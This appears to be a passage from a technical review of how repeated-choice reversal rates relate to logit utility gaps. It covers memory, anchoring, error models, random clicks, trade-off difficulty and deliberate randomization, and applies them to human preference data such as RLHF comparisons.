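With r = 0.32 and m = 0.3, the observed rate is 0.224, and the formula returns a scaled gap of 1.91 instead of 1.39. The person seems to pick their favoured option 87% of the time instead of 80%.

Recall distorts the scaled gap most when the options are close. On an exact tie, the same 30% recall lowers the reversal rate from 0.50 to 0.35, and the formula gives a gap of 1.23 instead of 0. On a pair with a true reversal rate of 0.10, the estimated gap rises only from 2.89 to 3.28.

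Researchers who knew m could divide the observed rate by 1 − m, but they can't work out m from two answers per pair. An observed rate of 0.224 fits 30% recall with a true rate of 0.32 just as well as no recall with a true rate of 0.224. A long series of answers from one person to one pair can help. If the person picks A 80% of the time, independent answers would change between about 32% of consecutive presentations, so a rate of only 22% indicates that the answers aren't independent.

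### Leaning towards the first answer

People may also think about the question again but lean towards what they said before. A simple model of this anchoring adds a constant, a, to the log odds of giving the same answer again. If the person picked A first, the log odds of A on the second presentation are x + a. If they picked B first, the log odds of A are x − a. Writing p₊ and p₋ for the resulting chances of picking A, the reversal rate is

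r = p(1 − p₊) + (1 − p)p₋

Suppose p is 0.8 and anchoring doubles the odds of repeating an answer, which means a = 0.69. The person then picks A 89% of the time after first answering A and 67% of the time after first answering B. The reversal rate is 0.8 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 0.67, or about 0.22, nearly the same as with 30% recall.

The table compares the two models on pairs of different difficulty. The anchoring strengths roughly match the recall shares in the middle row.

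| True reversal rate | 30% recall | Anchoring doubles the odds | 60% recall | Anchoring multiplies the odds by five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Recall lowers every rate by the same proportion, but anchoring lowers the rate proportionally more on close pairs than on easy ones, because a small push is enough to decide a close choice. If anchoring is weak, most experiments can't detect this difference. If it is strong, correcting for recall instead gives the wrong rate for easy pairs. For example, dividing the bottom-right rate by 0.4, as though 60% of the answers were copies, gives 0.13 instead of the true 0.10.

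Slips on easy pairs distinguish the two models better. In the bottom row, people pick their less favoured option about 5% of the time. They would repeat that slip 34% of the time with 30% recall, because people who recall their first answer copy it even when it was a mistake, but only 10% of the time with anchoring that doubles the odds. This comparison requires many repeated pairs with a clearly better option, since only about 53 in 1,000 would have a slip in the first answer.

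### When the preference itself changes

If a person's choice probability moves from p₁ to p₂ between the two answers, their reversal rate is (p₁ − p₂)² higher than the average of the rates they would have had if it had stayed at p₁ or at p₂. The same expression applies to side bias.

Small changes therefore add little to the reversal rate. Someone whose choice probability moves from 0.9 to 0.7 adds only 0.04, but someone who moves from 0.8 to 0.2 adds 0.36. The probability may also change without a change in taste, because the person understands the question better the second time or reads the labelling instructions differently.

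### What a longer lag does

Abercrombie and colleagues found only two annotation papers in their review that specifically tested how the time between answers affects consistency. Li and colleagues (2010) had annotators match the words of a sentence to the words of its translation, then do it again after one week, two weeks or a month. Consistency fell steadily as the interval grew. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) repeated ratings on a scale after a few minutes to a few days, and also found more inconsistency at longer intervals. Abercrombie and colleagues chose a two-week interval for their own relabelling experiment partly because of these results. With gambles, Spicer and colleagues also found that agreement fell as more rounds separated two answers.

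People may reverse more of their choices after a longer lag because they have forgotten their first answers or because their preferences have changed. Suppose the reversal rate is 0.224 after ten minutes and 0.32 after two weeks. If the true rate is 0.32 throughout and people copied 30% of their answers from memory at the short lag, the longer lag gives the better measurement and the correct scaled gap is 1.39. If instead nobody remembered anything, the true rate is 0.224, and about 17% of preferences flipped within the two weeks, the shorter lag gives the better measurement and the correct gap is 1.91.

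Testing more lags doesn't necessarily distinguish forgetting from changes in preference. If the reversal rate rises with the lag and then levels off, people may have completely forgotten their first answers. But preferences that fluctuate around a stable average would also produce a plateau, once the two occasions are far enough apart for the preferences to be unrelated.

The type of task can suggest why consistency declines. Matching words to their translations depends little on taste, so fading memory seems a more likely reason than a change in taste, although annotators' understanding of the instructions could also change over a month.

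### Does the previous choice matter?

A person's answer can also depend on the question they answered just before. Someone who has just taken a risky gamble might want to take another, or might feel it's time to play safe. Wilcox designed an experiment to detect this kind of influence.

The 204 people each made 100 choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. Twelve of the pairs, called targets, appeared twice, fifty questions apart. Wilcox placed a lead-in pair just before each presentation of a target. One of a target's two lead-ins was meant to make the risky gamble attractive, and the other was meant to make the safe one attractive. People took the risky gamble in 87% of the risky lead-ins and the safe gamble in 85% of the safe ones. In about 76% of cases, a person chose the risky gamble just before one presentation of a target and the safe gamble just before the other.

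Wilcox used these cases to score each person on each target. The score was 1 if they took the risky gamble only after a risky choice, −1 if they took it only after a safe choice, and 0 if they chose the same way both times. Targets without opposite lead-in choices also scored 0. The average score was 0.0069 (standard error 0.0084), so Wilcox detected no effect of the preceding choice. Dividing by the 76% of cases that could show an effect gives a shift of about one percentage point, with a 95% interval from roughly −1 to 3 points.

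People also took the risky gamble about as often in the second half as in the first. The share of risky choices rose by an average of 0.4 percentage points (standard error 0.9). Several earlier experiments had found that people became more cautious as they went along, which would have changed their choice probabilities between the two presentations.

Opposite habits could still cancel out in the average if some people tend to repeat the kind of choice they have just made and others tend to alternate. Wilcox acknowledges this and notes that the experiment wasn't designed to detect such differences.

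A more serious limitation for a repeat test is that the experiment assumes, and so can't show, that people had no memory across the fifty questions. If everyone had remembered their first answer to every target and repeated it, all the scores would have been zero, and the result would have looked like perfect independence. Wilcox defends the assumption by arguing that people remember recent events best, so any influence should be strongest from the question just before. People also tend to remember the start of a sequence, but Wilcox put only practice pairs there. Both arguments are reasonable, but Wilcox accepts that there is room for doubt. The experiment supports treating neighbouring questions as independent, at least when people see one pair of simple gambles at a time and one randomly drawn choice pays, but it doesn't test whether two answers to the same question are independent.

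### Separating errors from changes of mind

Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency to test models of risky decision making*, separate noise from changes of mind by repeating comparisons both within and between blocks of an experiment. Their true-and-error model assumes that within a block, a person has one true preference about each pair but gives the opposite answer by mistake with probability e, which must be below one half. The true preference may differ between blocks.

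If a pair appears twice in a block, the answers differ when exactly one of them is a mistake, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). Now compare answers from two different blocks, and let d be the chance that the true preference has changed. If it has, the answers differ when both are correct or both are mistakes, which has probability (1 − e)² + e². Combining the two cases gives

r = 2e(1 − e) + d(1 − 2e)²

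For example, if people reverse 18% of the time within blocks, e is 0.10. If they reverse 25% of the time across blocks, then d = (0.25 − 0.18)/0.64, so preferences changed in about 11% of cases. The within-block rate converts to a scaled gap of 2.20 and the across-block rate to 1.76. Researchers who used only the across-block rate would count those changes of preference as noise.

This calculation assumes that people don't remember their answers within a block. If the true reversal rate is 25% both within and across blocks, but people copy 28% of their earlier answers within a block and none across blocks, the observed rates are also 18% within blocks and 25% across them. No preference has changed, and the correct scaled gap is 1.76. The two presentations in a block therefore have to be far enough apart for people to forget their answer but close enough for their preference to stay the same.

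The model lets each pair have its own error rate but doesn't specify how that rate depends on the utility gap. With a single pair and a stable preference, the error rate e is just 1 − p, where p is the choice probability.

Birnbaum and Bahra applied the model to 102 undergraduates, who chose between gambles in two sessions a week apart. Each block included two pairs in which one gamble was better in every respect, though not obviously so. In one pair, the better gamble had 90 tickets worth $96, five worth $14 and five worth $12. The worse one had 85 tickets worth $96, five worth $90 and ten worth $12. Raising five of the worse gamble's tickets from $90 to $96 and five from $12 to $14 turns it into the better one.

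Most people picked the worse gamble most of the time. The median estimated error rate was 0.17, which implies a 28% reversal rate within blocks. The median estimated chance of truly preferring the worse gamble was 88%. Some people seem to have learned during the experiment. Among those who completed at least ten blocks, the share of worse choices fell from 69% in the first two blocks to 60% in the ninth and tenth.

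If preferences change between blocks, a person's choices of the worse gamble should bunch in the same blocks. Birnbaum and Bahra illustrate this with an imaginary participant, Joe, who picks the worse gamble in both pairs in four of 20 blocks, in one pair in four blocks, and in neither pair in 12. Joe picks the worse gamble 30% of the time, so if his choices were independent, he would pick it in both pairs in about two blocks instead of four. Among the real participants whose estimated preferences varied, 34 showed this bunching and 12 showed the opposite.

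These error rates come from two similar pairs rather than from exact repeats. Over 21 blocks, one person picked the worse gamble 20 times in one pair and three times in the other. That person probably saw the two pairs differently, but the mismatches count as errors in the model. Birnbaum and Bahra suggest that this may be why the model appeared to fit poorly for seven of the 102 people.

### The dispute over independence

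Researchers have long disagreed about whether repeated choices are independent. The true-and-error model represents one side, and Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) represent the other. In an updated version of Tversky's experiment, they had each of 18 people make 800 choices in a single session, including 20 for each pair in three sets of gambles. They found little evidence of circular preferences, using a statistical test that treated one person's 20 answers to a pair as independent draws with a fixed choice probability.

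*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts two models in which a person's preferences can vary. Regenwetter and colleagues assume that people draw a preference independently for each choice. In the true-and-error model, a preference lasts for a whole block and only the errors are independent.

The share of choices for each option can hide the pattern in a person's preferences. In one of Birnbaum's examples, someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in 66 of 100 blocks, and has the reverse preferences in the other 34, so their preferences are circular in every block. But over all the blocks they pick A over B 66% of the time, B over C 66% of the time and A over C 34% of the time, and these shares satisfy the condition that Regenwetter and colleagues tested.

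In *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, Birnbaum (2012) then reanalysed ten of the pairs from their experiment. Birnbaum counted how many of each person's answers changed between any two rounds of the ten pairs. On average, people changed 23% of their answers, from 2% for the most consistent to 43% for the least. If answers are independent and choice probabilities stay fixed, any two rounds should differ by the same amount, apart from chance. Birnbaum checked this by shuffling the order of each person's answers to each pair 100,000 times and comparing the results with the real data.

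For four of the 18 people, the number of changes varied significantly more between rounds than in the shuffled data. For six, the number of changes was significantly related to how far apart the rounds were, and for 15 it tended to rise with that distance. Eight people had a significant result on at least one of the two tests, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant result per test. One person gave noticeably different answers in the first three or four rounds, and none of the 100,000 shuffles varied as much as that person's real answers.

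Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), a group that includes Regenwetter, defended the original analysis in *Reply*. They used a different test, which counts how often a person changes their answer between consecutive presentations of the same pair. With 20 presentations there are 19 chances to change, so independence predicts an average of 38p(1 − p) changes, where p is the probability of choosing a given option. Only 17 of 540 tests, about 3%, rejected independence.

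This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test is bad at detecting recall. Suppose someone picks A 16 times out of 20. If their answers were independent, we would expect about 6.1 changes, and the test rejects independence only if there are two or fewer. If they copied 30% of their answers from the previous presentation, the expected number would fall to 4.3, and the test would usually miss the copying. The test also raises fewer false alarms than its nominal 5% when the pair is lopsided. If the answers are independent, every ordering of 16 As and four Bs is equally likely, and only 0.4% of them have two or fewer changes. The standard error that Cha and colleagues use treats consecutive changes as unrelated, which is true only when p is 0.5. A rejection rate of 3% could therefore be higher than chance would produce.

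Cha and colleagues also criticised Birnbaum's tests because, when they simulated independent answers, the tests rejected independence between 4.2% and 6.4% of the time instead of exactly 5%. This flaw is real but small, since even with a false-alarm rate of 6.4%, the tests would reject independence for six or more of 18 people in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

Cha and colleagues' stronger objection is that the results differed across the three sets of gambles. The sets were mixed together in one session, so a person whose preferences changed should have failed the tests in all three, and nobody did. But in each set, four to six people failed the variation test and five failed the distance test, which is well above chance. With only 20 answers per pair, the tests will miss many people whose answers are mildly dependent, so the lack of overlap isn't surprising. Cha and colleagues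 also allow that there may be small violations of independence.

Birnbaum attributes the effect of distance to changing preferences, but fading memory would also make neighbouring rounds more alike. Two of the sets offered very similar amounts of cash, while the third offered prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals, which Cha and colleagues expected people to recognise more easily. If memory were the main cause, the third set should have produced the most failures, but it didn't. The experiment also included 200 irrelevant choices to make the repeats harder to recognise.

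Cha and colleagues also criticized the idea of a block. In the true-and-error model, preferences can change between blocks but not within them, yet participants don't know where a block begins. In Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment, some pairs appeared twice before others had appeared once. The model needs the block assumption to make testable predictions, because it could explain any set of answers if preferences could change at any moment.

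Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, made the model more realistic by letting preferences drift from session to session, so that sessions close together tend to share preferences. They still attribute reversals within a short session to error. Birnbaum and Quan (2020), in *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, simulated data from 57 versions of the process, some of which violated the model's assumptions, and concluded that the analysis is robust to certain violations. Simulations like these can't show which violations occur in real people's answers.

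Some people's repeated choices probably depend weakly on each other. Treating the answers as independent still seems reasonable for a first estimate of the reversal rate, but it is riskier when the repeats are days apart or the items are easy to remember.

### Checks to run

To help separate memory from changes of preference, researchers can repeat some pairs after about 20 questions, others after about 100, and others a week later. Assigning pairs to these lags at random keeps difficulty from differing systematically between them. Preferences have little time to change within an hour, so a rise in the rate of changed answers between the two shorter lags points towards memory. If those two rates are equal but the rate a week later is higher, a change of preference is more likely. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 18% from one of 25%, researchers need about 540 independent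 repeats at each lag.

At the end of the session, researchers can show people some of the repeated pairs along with some new ones and ask which they saw more than once. Asking earlier would alert people to the repeats. The new pairs show how often people claim to recognise something they haven't seen. If people change their answers as often on the repeated pairs they recognise as on those they don't, memory probably has little effect. Fewer changes on recognised pairs are harder to interpret, because people may remember a pair better when they have a strong opinion about it.

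Asking people what they chose the first time is less useful, because someone who remembers nothing and names their latest choice would still be right 68% of the time if the true reversal rate is 32%.

Changing how a question is presented makes a repeat harder to recognise. With gambles, researchers can list the prizes in a different order or replace a table with a chart. If people reverse their choices more often on altered repeats than on exact ones at the same lag, they may have been copying their earlier answers on the exact repeats, or the new presentation may have changed what they preferred. To check for the second possibility, researchers can show each version to a separate group and compare the choice shares. A clear difference means that the new presentation affected people's choices. Equal shares make this less likely but don't rule it out, since the change could push different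 people in opposite directions. Rewording is harder with chatbot responses, where the wording is often part of what people are judging.

Copying a remembered answer should take less time than making a new choice, so response times can help detect recall. Because people also speed up with practice, researchers should compare the repeats with new pairs of similar difficulty at the same point in the session. If people answer the repeats much faster than the new pairs and rarely reverse their choices, recall is a plausible explanation, but they may just be reading familiar text faster while still thinking about the choice. Response times are less useful for detecting changes of preference, because someone who has firmly changed their mind can answer as quickly as someone who hasn't.

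## Testing the logit rule against other models of error

Even when people's answers are independent and their preferences are stable, a reversal rate gives the right scaled gap only if the logit rule describes their errors. Suppose someone reverses 18% of their choices on a pair, which implies a scaled gap of 2.20 under the logit rule. The same rate could also come from someone who has a firm preference but picks the wrong option by accident 10% of the time, since 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18.

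The two explanations make different predictions about other pairs. The logit rule predicts reversals 2.4% of the time if the utility gap is twice as large and 37.5% of the time if it is half as large. A 10% tremble predicts 18% in both cases. Testing the logit rule therefore requires pairs of different difficulty.

### Three models of error

Harless and Camerer (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, used the constant-error model, in which trembles are the only source of noise. If the person prefers A and trembles with probability e,

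p = 1 − e

Harless and Camerer assumed that e was the same for every question and every person.

Orme and Hey instead added noise to the utility gap. The person picks A when Δu + ε is above zero, where ε is a random error with an average of zero. This gives

p = F(Δu/σ)

where σ is the size of the noise and F is the cumulative distribution of the error. Orme and Hey used a normal distribution. A logistic distribution gives the logit rule, with β equal to 1/σ. *Risk Aversion Reversals* describes this family of models, called Fechnerian, as the most widely used for recovering risk preferences from noisy choices.

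In the random-preference model, people make no errors at all, but their tastes vary. Each time they face a question, they draw a taste θ, such as a degree of caution, and choose the option that is best according to it:

p = Pr(U(A; θ) > U(B; θ))

The probability that a person chooses A is the share of their possible tastes that favour A. Because the person draws a new taste for every question, two answers to the same pair are independent, unlike in the true-and-error model, where a preference lasts for a whole block.

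Some made-up gambles show how much the models' predictions can differ. All three models give a reversal rate of 18% when the person chooses between $10 for certain and a 50% chance of $40. The constant-error model has an e of 0.10. The logit model uses average payoff as the utility, with a β of 0.22 per dollar. In the random-preference model, the utility of z dollars is z^α, and the person draws α uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4. They take the gamble whenever α is above 0.5, which happens 90% of the time.

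| Pair | Constant error | Logit | Random preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 for certain, or a 50% chance of $40 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| $10 for certain, or a 50% chance of $30 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| $10 for certain, or a 90% chance of $100 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| $30 for certain, or a 50% chance of $120 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| A 50% chance of $39, or a 50% chance of $40 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

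The second and third rows separate the constant-error model from the other two, which both predict more reversals on close pairs and almost none on obvious ones. All the prizes in the fourth row are three times as large as in the first, which triples the utility gap in the logit model but doesn't change which tastes favour the gamble.

The last row is the most useful test of the logit rule. A 50% chance of $40 dominates a 50% chance of $39, meaning it is at least as good in every respect and better in one. Anyone who likes money should prefer the larger prize, however cautious they are, so the random-preference model predicts no reversals. But the average payoffs are only 50 cents apart, so the logit rule treats the pair as nearly a tie.

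### What lottery experiments have found

People seldom choose dominated options when the dominance is easy to see. In Loomes and Sugden's experiment, a constant error rate large enough to explain the reversals on the ordinary pairs would have produced about 94 such choices, but participants made only 13. A model that adds noise to the utility gap also predicts too many, because the two lotteries in each dominance pair were close in value. The random-preference model comes closest, but it predicts none, so even one such choice contradicts it.

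*A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice* (Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, 2002) compared all three models using the answers from that experiment. There were two samples of 46 people, and each person answered 90 problems. The paper tested various combinations of the error models with expected utility theory and with rank-dependent theory, in which the weight a person gives to a prize depends on how it ranks among the possible prizes. The best-fitting combination was rank-dependent theory with random preferences and a tremble. The tremble accounts for the occasional dominated choice. Trembles became less frequent as people gained experience, which suggests that part of the noise came from unfamiliarity with the task.

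Carbone and Hey (1999) got a more mixed result in *Which Error Story is Best?*, which reanalysed the answers of Orme and Hey's 80 participants. They paired each of nine theories of preference with either a constant error or normally distributed noise, then ranked the 18 combinations for each person by how well they fitted, with a penalty for extra parameters. They didn't test random preferences. Constant error did somewhat better overall, but the results varied greatly between people. For some people, nearly all the constant-error versions ranked above the normal-noise versions, and for others the order was reversed. Carbone and Hey concluded that looking for a single best error model for everybody would be seriously misleading.

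The rankings probably exaggerate how sharply people differ. Most of the nine theories are close variants of each other, so if one fits slightly better with a constant error, the rest probably will too. A small advantage can therefore put all nine constant-error versions at the top of someone's ranking. Constant error performs well overall, but this result is hard to generalize to other question sets because it does so badly on Loomes and Sugden's dominated pairs.

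### Noise that depends on the comparison

The logit rule can be relaxed by letting some options be noisier than others. A complicated gamble might be harder to value than a simple one, for example. *Testing the ‘standard’ model of stochastic choice under risk* (Butler, Isoni and Loomes, 2012) tested whether this is enough to explain people's choices. The experiment used two bets. The long shot was a 25% chance of £40, and the safer bet was a 90% chance of £10 for half of the 138 participants and a 65% chance of £10 for the rest. Participants compared each bet with each of four certain amounts, from £4 to £10, and with each of four chances of winning £60, from 10% to 25%. They made every choice at least three times.

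People choose a bet less often as the alternative improves. If the value of the bet is noisy, this decline should be gradual. So if the long shot is noisier than the safer bet, the decline should be more gradual for the long shot, whether the alternative is a certain amount or a chance of £60.

Choices of the long shot declined more gradually than choices of the safer bet when the alternatives were certain amounts, but more steeply when the alternatives were chances of £60. When Butler and colleagues scored each person separately, 101 of the 138 showed a shift in this direction and 19 showed the opposite. Three repeats are too few to draw a curve for each person, but the imbalance makes it unlikely that the pattern comes only from pooling people with different tastes.

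Random preferences can explain this. Suppose someone's α varies between 0.5 and 1. The cash they consider as good as the long shot then varies from £2.50 to £10, while the cash they consider as good as a 90% chance of £10 varies only from £8.10 to £9. The long shot therefore looks much noisier when measured in cash. But the safer bet looks noisier when each bet is measured by the equivalent chance of winning £60, which varies from 15% to 37% for the safer bet and only from 17% to 20% for the long shot.

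Butler and colleagues reproduced the pattern with twenty utility functions of this kind and with a newer model in which the noise depends on both options. Their experiment is therefore evidence against independent noise, but it doesn't establish that tastes fluctuate. Either way, a β measured by comparing bets with cash may not describe the same person's choices between two bets.

### When some answers are random clicks

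A realistic model may need both a tremble and noise that depends on the gap. Suppose a person clicks at random with probability c and otherwise follows the logit rule. Half of the random clicks land on the preferred option, so

p = c/2 + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−x))

If 10% of answers are random clicks, p can't exceed 0.95, however large the gap is. The reversal rate therefore never falls below 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, which is 9.5%.

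The table shows what happens when a researcher applies the usual conversion formula to this person's reversal rate.

| True scaled gap | Reversal rate without random clicks | Reversal rate with 10% random clicks | Scaled gap from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 2.65 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 2.90 |

The clicks barely affect close pairs, where people reverse often anyway. On easy pairs, the clicks account for most of the reversals, and the formula never gives a gap above 2.94. The ratios between gaps also shrink. The largest gap in the table is six times the smallest, but the estimated ratio is only about three.

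When one logit model is fitted to all the pairs at once, random clicks on pairs with large gaps can distort its predictions for the close pairs. At a scaled gap of 6, a plain logit model predicts that the person will pick the worse option about once in 400 answers, but random clicks raise this to about once in 19. Fitting the model to these extra mistakes lowers β, so the model predicts too much noise on the close pairs.

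A researcher who knows c can remove the effect of the clicks before converting the rate:

r without clicks = 1/2 − (1/2 − observed r)/(1 − c)²

For example, with c at 0.10, an observed rate of 0.27 becomes 0.21. The correction is unreliable on easy pairs, where misclicks cause nearly all the reversals and a small error in c changes the estimated gap a lot. A negative corrected rate means that c is too high. If people reverse on only 5% of the easiest pairs, the corrected rate is negative with c at 0.10, and c can't be more than about 0.05.

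Christiano, Leike and colleagues used a term like this in an early RLHF paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained AI systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots by having contractors compare video clips one or two seconds long, which took the contractors three to five seconds per comparison on average. When fitting the reward model, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that an answer was uniformly random, because they expected people to make some mistakes even when the difference in reward was extreme. The standard reward model in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is a Bradley-Terry model without this term.

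### Hard trade-offs

Random clicks add the same amount of error to every pair. But some pairs may be harder to compare, even when the utility gap is the same. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that comparisons become difficult when people have to weigh large advantages against large disadvantages. They measure how easy a comparison is by dividing the difference in value by the dissimilarity of the options. For consumer products, dissimilarity is the sum of the absolute differences on each feature.

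Suppose one phone plan costs $5 less per month than another. If the plans have the same fixed fee and the cheaper one saves $5 on data, the ratio is 5/5 = 1, and the cheaper plan dominates the other. If the cheaper plan has a $20 higher fixed fee but saves $25 on data, the ratio is 5/(20 + 25), or about 0.11. A logit model with money as the utility predicts the same reversal rate for both pairs, because the cheaper plan saves $5 overall in each.

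Shubatt and Yang tested this with phone plans that had two to four kinds of fee. Participants chose for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, and could earn a bonus based on how much they saved the customer. Each person made 50 choices, and ten of the problems appeared twice. People reversed their choice about 5% of the time when one plan nearly dominated the other, and more than four times as often when the trade-offs were hardest.

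Hard trade-offs often involve options that are close in value, which could explain the result without any separate effect of difficulty. The researchers could check this in the phone-plan experiment because they had told people what to value and knew the exact saving in every pair. Moving from the hardest trade-offs to full dominance lowered the reversal rate by 19 percentage points, whether or not the regression controlled for the saving. With the saving held fixed, the ratio can change only because the plans become more or less dissimilar, so closeness to indifference can't explain the effect.

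The saving had no detectable effect of its own in that regression, but value gaps could still matter because the saving is already the numerator of the ratio. If the saving increases while the ratio stays fixed, the plans must become more dissimilar by the same proportion.

The same pattern appeared in choices between payments at different dates, where the reversal rate again rose about fourfold from 5%. It was weaker in lottery data from an earlier experiment, where the rate rose from 16% to nearly 30%, even though the repeats came directly after the originals. In both cases, Shubatt and Yang had to estimate the value gaps from people's choices, so they couldn't separate difficulty from closeness as cleanly. Their results held up under several models of preference.

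Differences between people are also an unlikely explanation. Shubatt and Yang compared each person's answers with that person's own earlier answers and assigned the problems at random, so careless people weren't more likely to get the hard ones.

A single β can't fit these results. Reversal rates of 5% and 20% convert to scaled gaps of 3.64 and 2.06. If the utility gap is the same in both cases, β has to be about 1.8 times as high for the easy comparison as for the hard one. In logit form, the simplest version of Shubatt and Yang's idea replaces β with β/d, where d is the dissimilarity of the two options. Their model uses a more flexible curve and includes a tremble, so people still make some mistakes when one option dominates.

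Changing the noise in this way improved predictions of lottery choices more than changing the theory of preference did. Shubatt and Yang's model explained 72% of the variation in choice shares across problems. Cumulative prospect theory, a leading psychological theory of risky choice, explained 59% when combined with ordinary logit errors. These figures describe choices pooled over many people, so they don't show that the model fits each person equally well.

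*Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) describes a broader class of models in which choice probabilities depend on the utility gap and on a separate difficulty parameter. With the utilities held fixed, choices become more random as difficulty increases. If people behave like this, a high reversal rate could mean that they hardly care which option they get, or that they care a lot but find the options hard to compare. This ambiguity is likely to arise with chatbot responses because, for example, one response may be more accurate and the other much clearer. If people often reversed their choice between them, a model with a single β would estimate that the two had nearly equal utilities.

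### How to run the test

To find out which model fails, researchers can repeat pairs that range widely in difficulty and plot the reversal rate against the utility gap. They have to measure the gap using something other than the plotted choices. If they estimate utilities by fitting a logit model to those choices, the fitting procedure will adjust the utilities to match the logit curve, and even random answers can seem to follow it.

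When people choose on behalf of someone else, as in the phone-plan experiment, the researchers can set the values themselves. Otherwise, they can ask each person to rate or price the options separately, preferably on another day. They shouldn't use a group's average ratings instead. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) asked two questions about snacks ten times each, and most people never changed their answer to either one. Nine of them ranked fruit snacks above 3 Musketeers and 3 Musketeers above M&M's, while six had the opposite ranking. Average ratings could make fruit snacks and M&M's look nearly tied, and the lack of reversals would then seem to contradict the logit rule.

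The question set should include some pairs that are close in value but have one plainly better option, and some with similar gaps in value but different trade-offs. With chatbot responses, researchers could make a plainly worse version by adding one small factual error and telling people which facts are correct.

| What the plot shows | What fails |
|---|---|
| Reversals become rarer as the gap grows | A constant error on its own |
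| The rate is the same at every gap | The logit rule |
| The rate levels off above zero on the easiest pairs | A logit model without random clicks |
| People rarely reverse when one option is slightly but plainly better | A logit model with a single β |
| People sometimes choose a plainly worse option | Random preferences without a tremble |
| Pairs with the same gap have different rates, depending on the trade-offs | A logit model with a single β |

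About 100 repeats of very easy pairs are enough to detect a high rate of random clicks. With a scaled gap of 6, a plain logit model predicts fewer than one reversal in 100 repeats, while 10% random clicks would produce about ten. Detecting a difference in β between easy and hard trade-offs takes more data, because researchers need enough repeats at each level of difficulty, with similar gaps across levels.

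Errors in the measured gap can produce a false floor. If a fifth of the pairs that seem easy are really ties, people will reverse on half of those, and the reversal rate across the pairs that seem easy will be 10% even if nobody clicks at random. Pairs with a plainly better option help distinguish the two explanations. Random clicks would cause about as many reversals on those pairs as on the other easy ones, but mismeasured ties wouldn't cause any.

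## Whether a reversal is an error

A person who picks A the first time and B the second may have made a mistake one of those times. They may also have found the options equally good, or picked each once on purpose because they wanted some of both. All three cases count towards the reversal rate, but only a mistake is noise in the sense of the logit rule.

If a reversal is a mistake, the person prefers one of the options and would reverse less often if they took more care. Over many repeats, the option they pick more often is probably the one they prefer.

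An indifferent person loses nothing by picking either option. If they pick at random, they reverse half the time, and the formula correctly gives a scaled gap, βΔu, of zero. But β cannot be estimated from this result, because βΔu is zero for any β when Δu is zero. Since the options are tied, the high reversal rate is not evidence of carelessness.

Someone who mixes on purpose chooses how often to pick each option. If they want A three times in four, they also intend to pick B the rest of the time, so more care wouldn't make them reverse less. The formula turns their 37.5% reversal rate into a scaled gap of 1.10, but that number only describes the mix they wanted. In random-preference models, a reversal isn't a mistake either, because the person's taste differs between the two answers.

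Flipping a coin to choose between two gambles can't help someone who follows expected utility theory, because the flip is worth the average of the two, which is never more than the better one. But it can help someone who isn't sure how to value the gambles and judges each option by its least favourable valuation. Suppose one valuation makes A worth $10 and B worth $4, and another makes A worth $4 and B worth $10. Each gamble is worth $4 at worst, but the flip is worth more than $4 under both valuations, so this person would rather flip.

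### Three repeats in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva tested whether people deliberately vary their choices when a comparison repeats. Eighty UCLA undergraduates chose between pairs of lotteries. In the first part, ten pairs came up three times each, far apart, and nobody told the students that pairs would repeat. In a later part, seven of the pairs came up three times in a row, and the students knew this in advance. Payment depended on one choice drawn at random from the two parts, so picking each lottery some of the time amounted to a gamble between them.

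When the repeats were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer on at least one pair, compared with 71% when the repeats came in a row. Nearly all the changes were on the four hard pairs, where neither lottery was clearly better. On each of those, 39% to 51% of students changed their answer when the repeats were far apart, and 33% to 48% did when they came in a row. This works out to average reversal rates of about 30% and 27%, so knowing about the repeats made surprisingly little difference.

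Forgetting can't explain a changed answer a few seconds later, and the students don't seem to have thought the question through again. When they saw the same hard pair several times in a row, they took a median of seven seconds over the first choice and two seconds over each repeat, which is about as long as they took to repeat a choice when one lottery was better in every respect.

Some students even paid to randomize. When each pair came up a fourth time in the first part, students could also pay one token, worth five cents, to have the computer flip a coin between the lotteries. Twenty-nine percent did so at least once, mostly on hard pairs. Someone who follows expected utility theory would never pay for the flip, because they could have the better lottery for free.

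At the end, the researchers asked students who had changed their answers when a question was repeated several times in a row why they had changed them. Of the 52 whose replies two assistants classified the same way, 41 (79%) had changed their answers deliberately, usually to hedge or diversify. Six had changed their minds, one was indifferent, and none reported a mistake. The 79% may be too high, because asking people why they did something invites them to give a reason.

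The result also holds for larger stakes and other kinds of choices. When 26 Caltech students faced one of the hard pairs three times in a row for stakes ten times as high, half changed their answer. So did 34% of 47 students choosing between payments at different dates, and 42% of 57 students choosing how to divide money among three people.

Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that deliberate mixing is the main reason for the reversals in their data. This conclusion depends on a person's tastes, or their impression of the lotteries, staying the same for the few seconds between consecutive repeats. They acknowledge that their data don't rule out a model in which new noise affects each choice, even when people know the question is identical.

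### Twenty answers on one screen

In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen showed 84 students each question twenty times on one screen. The questions included gambles and simple two-player games. If a question was drawn for payment, one of its twenty answers counted. They called a student a mixer if the student's most common answer appeared fewer than 18 times. Mixing seems to be a fairly stable habit, since 52% of the students mixed in all four kinds of question and 17% never mixed.

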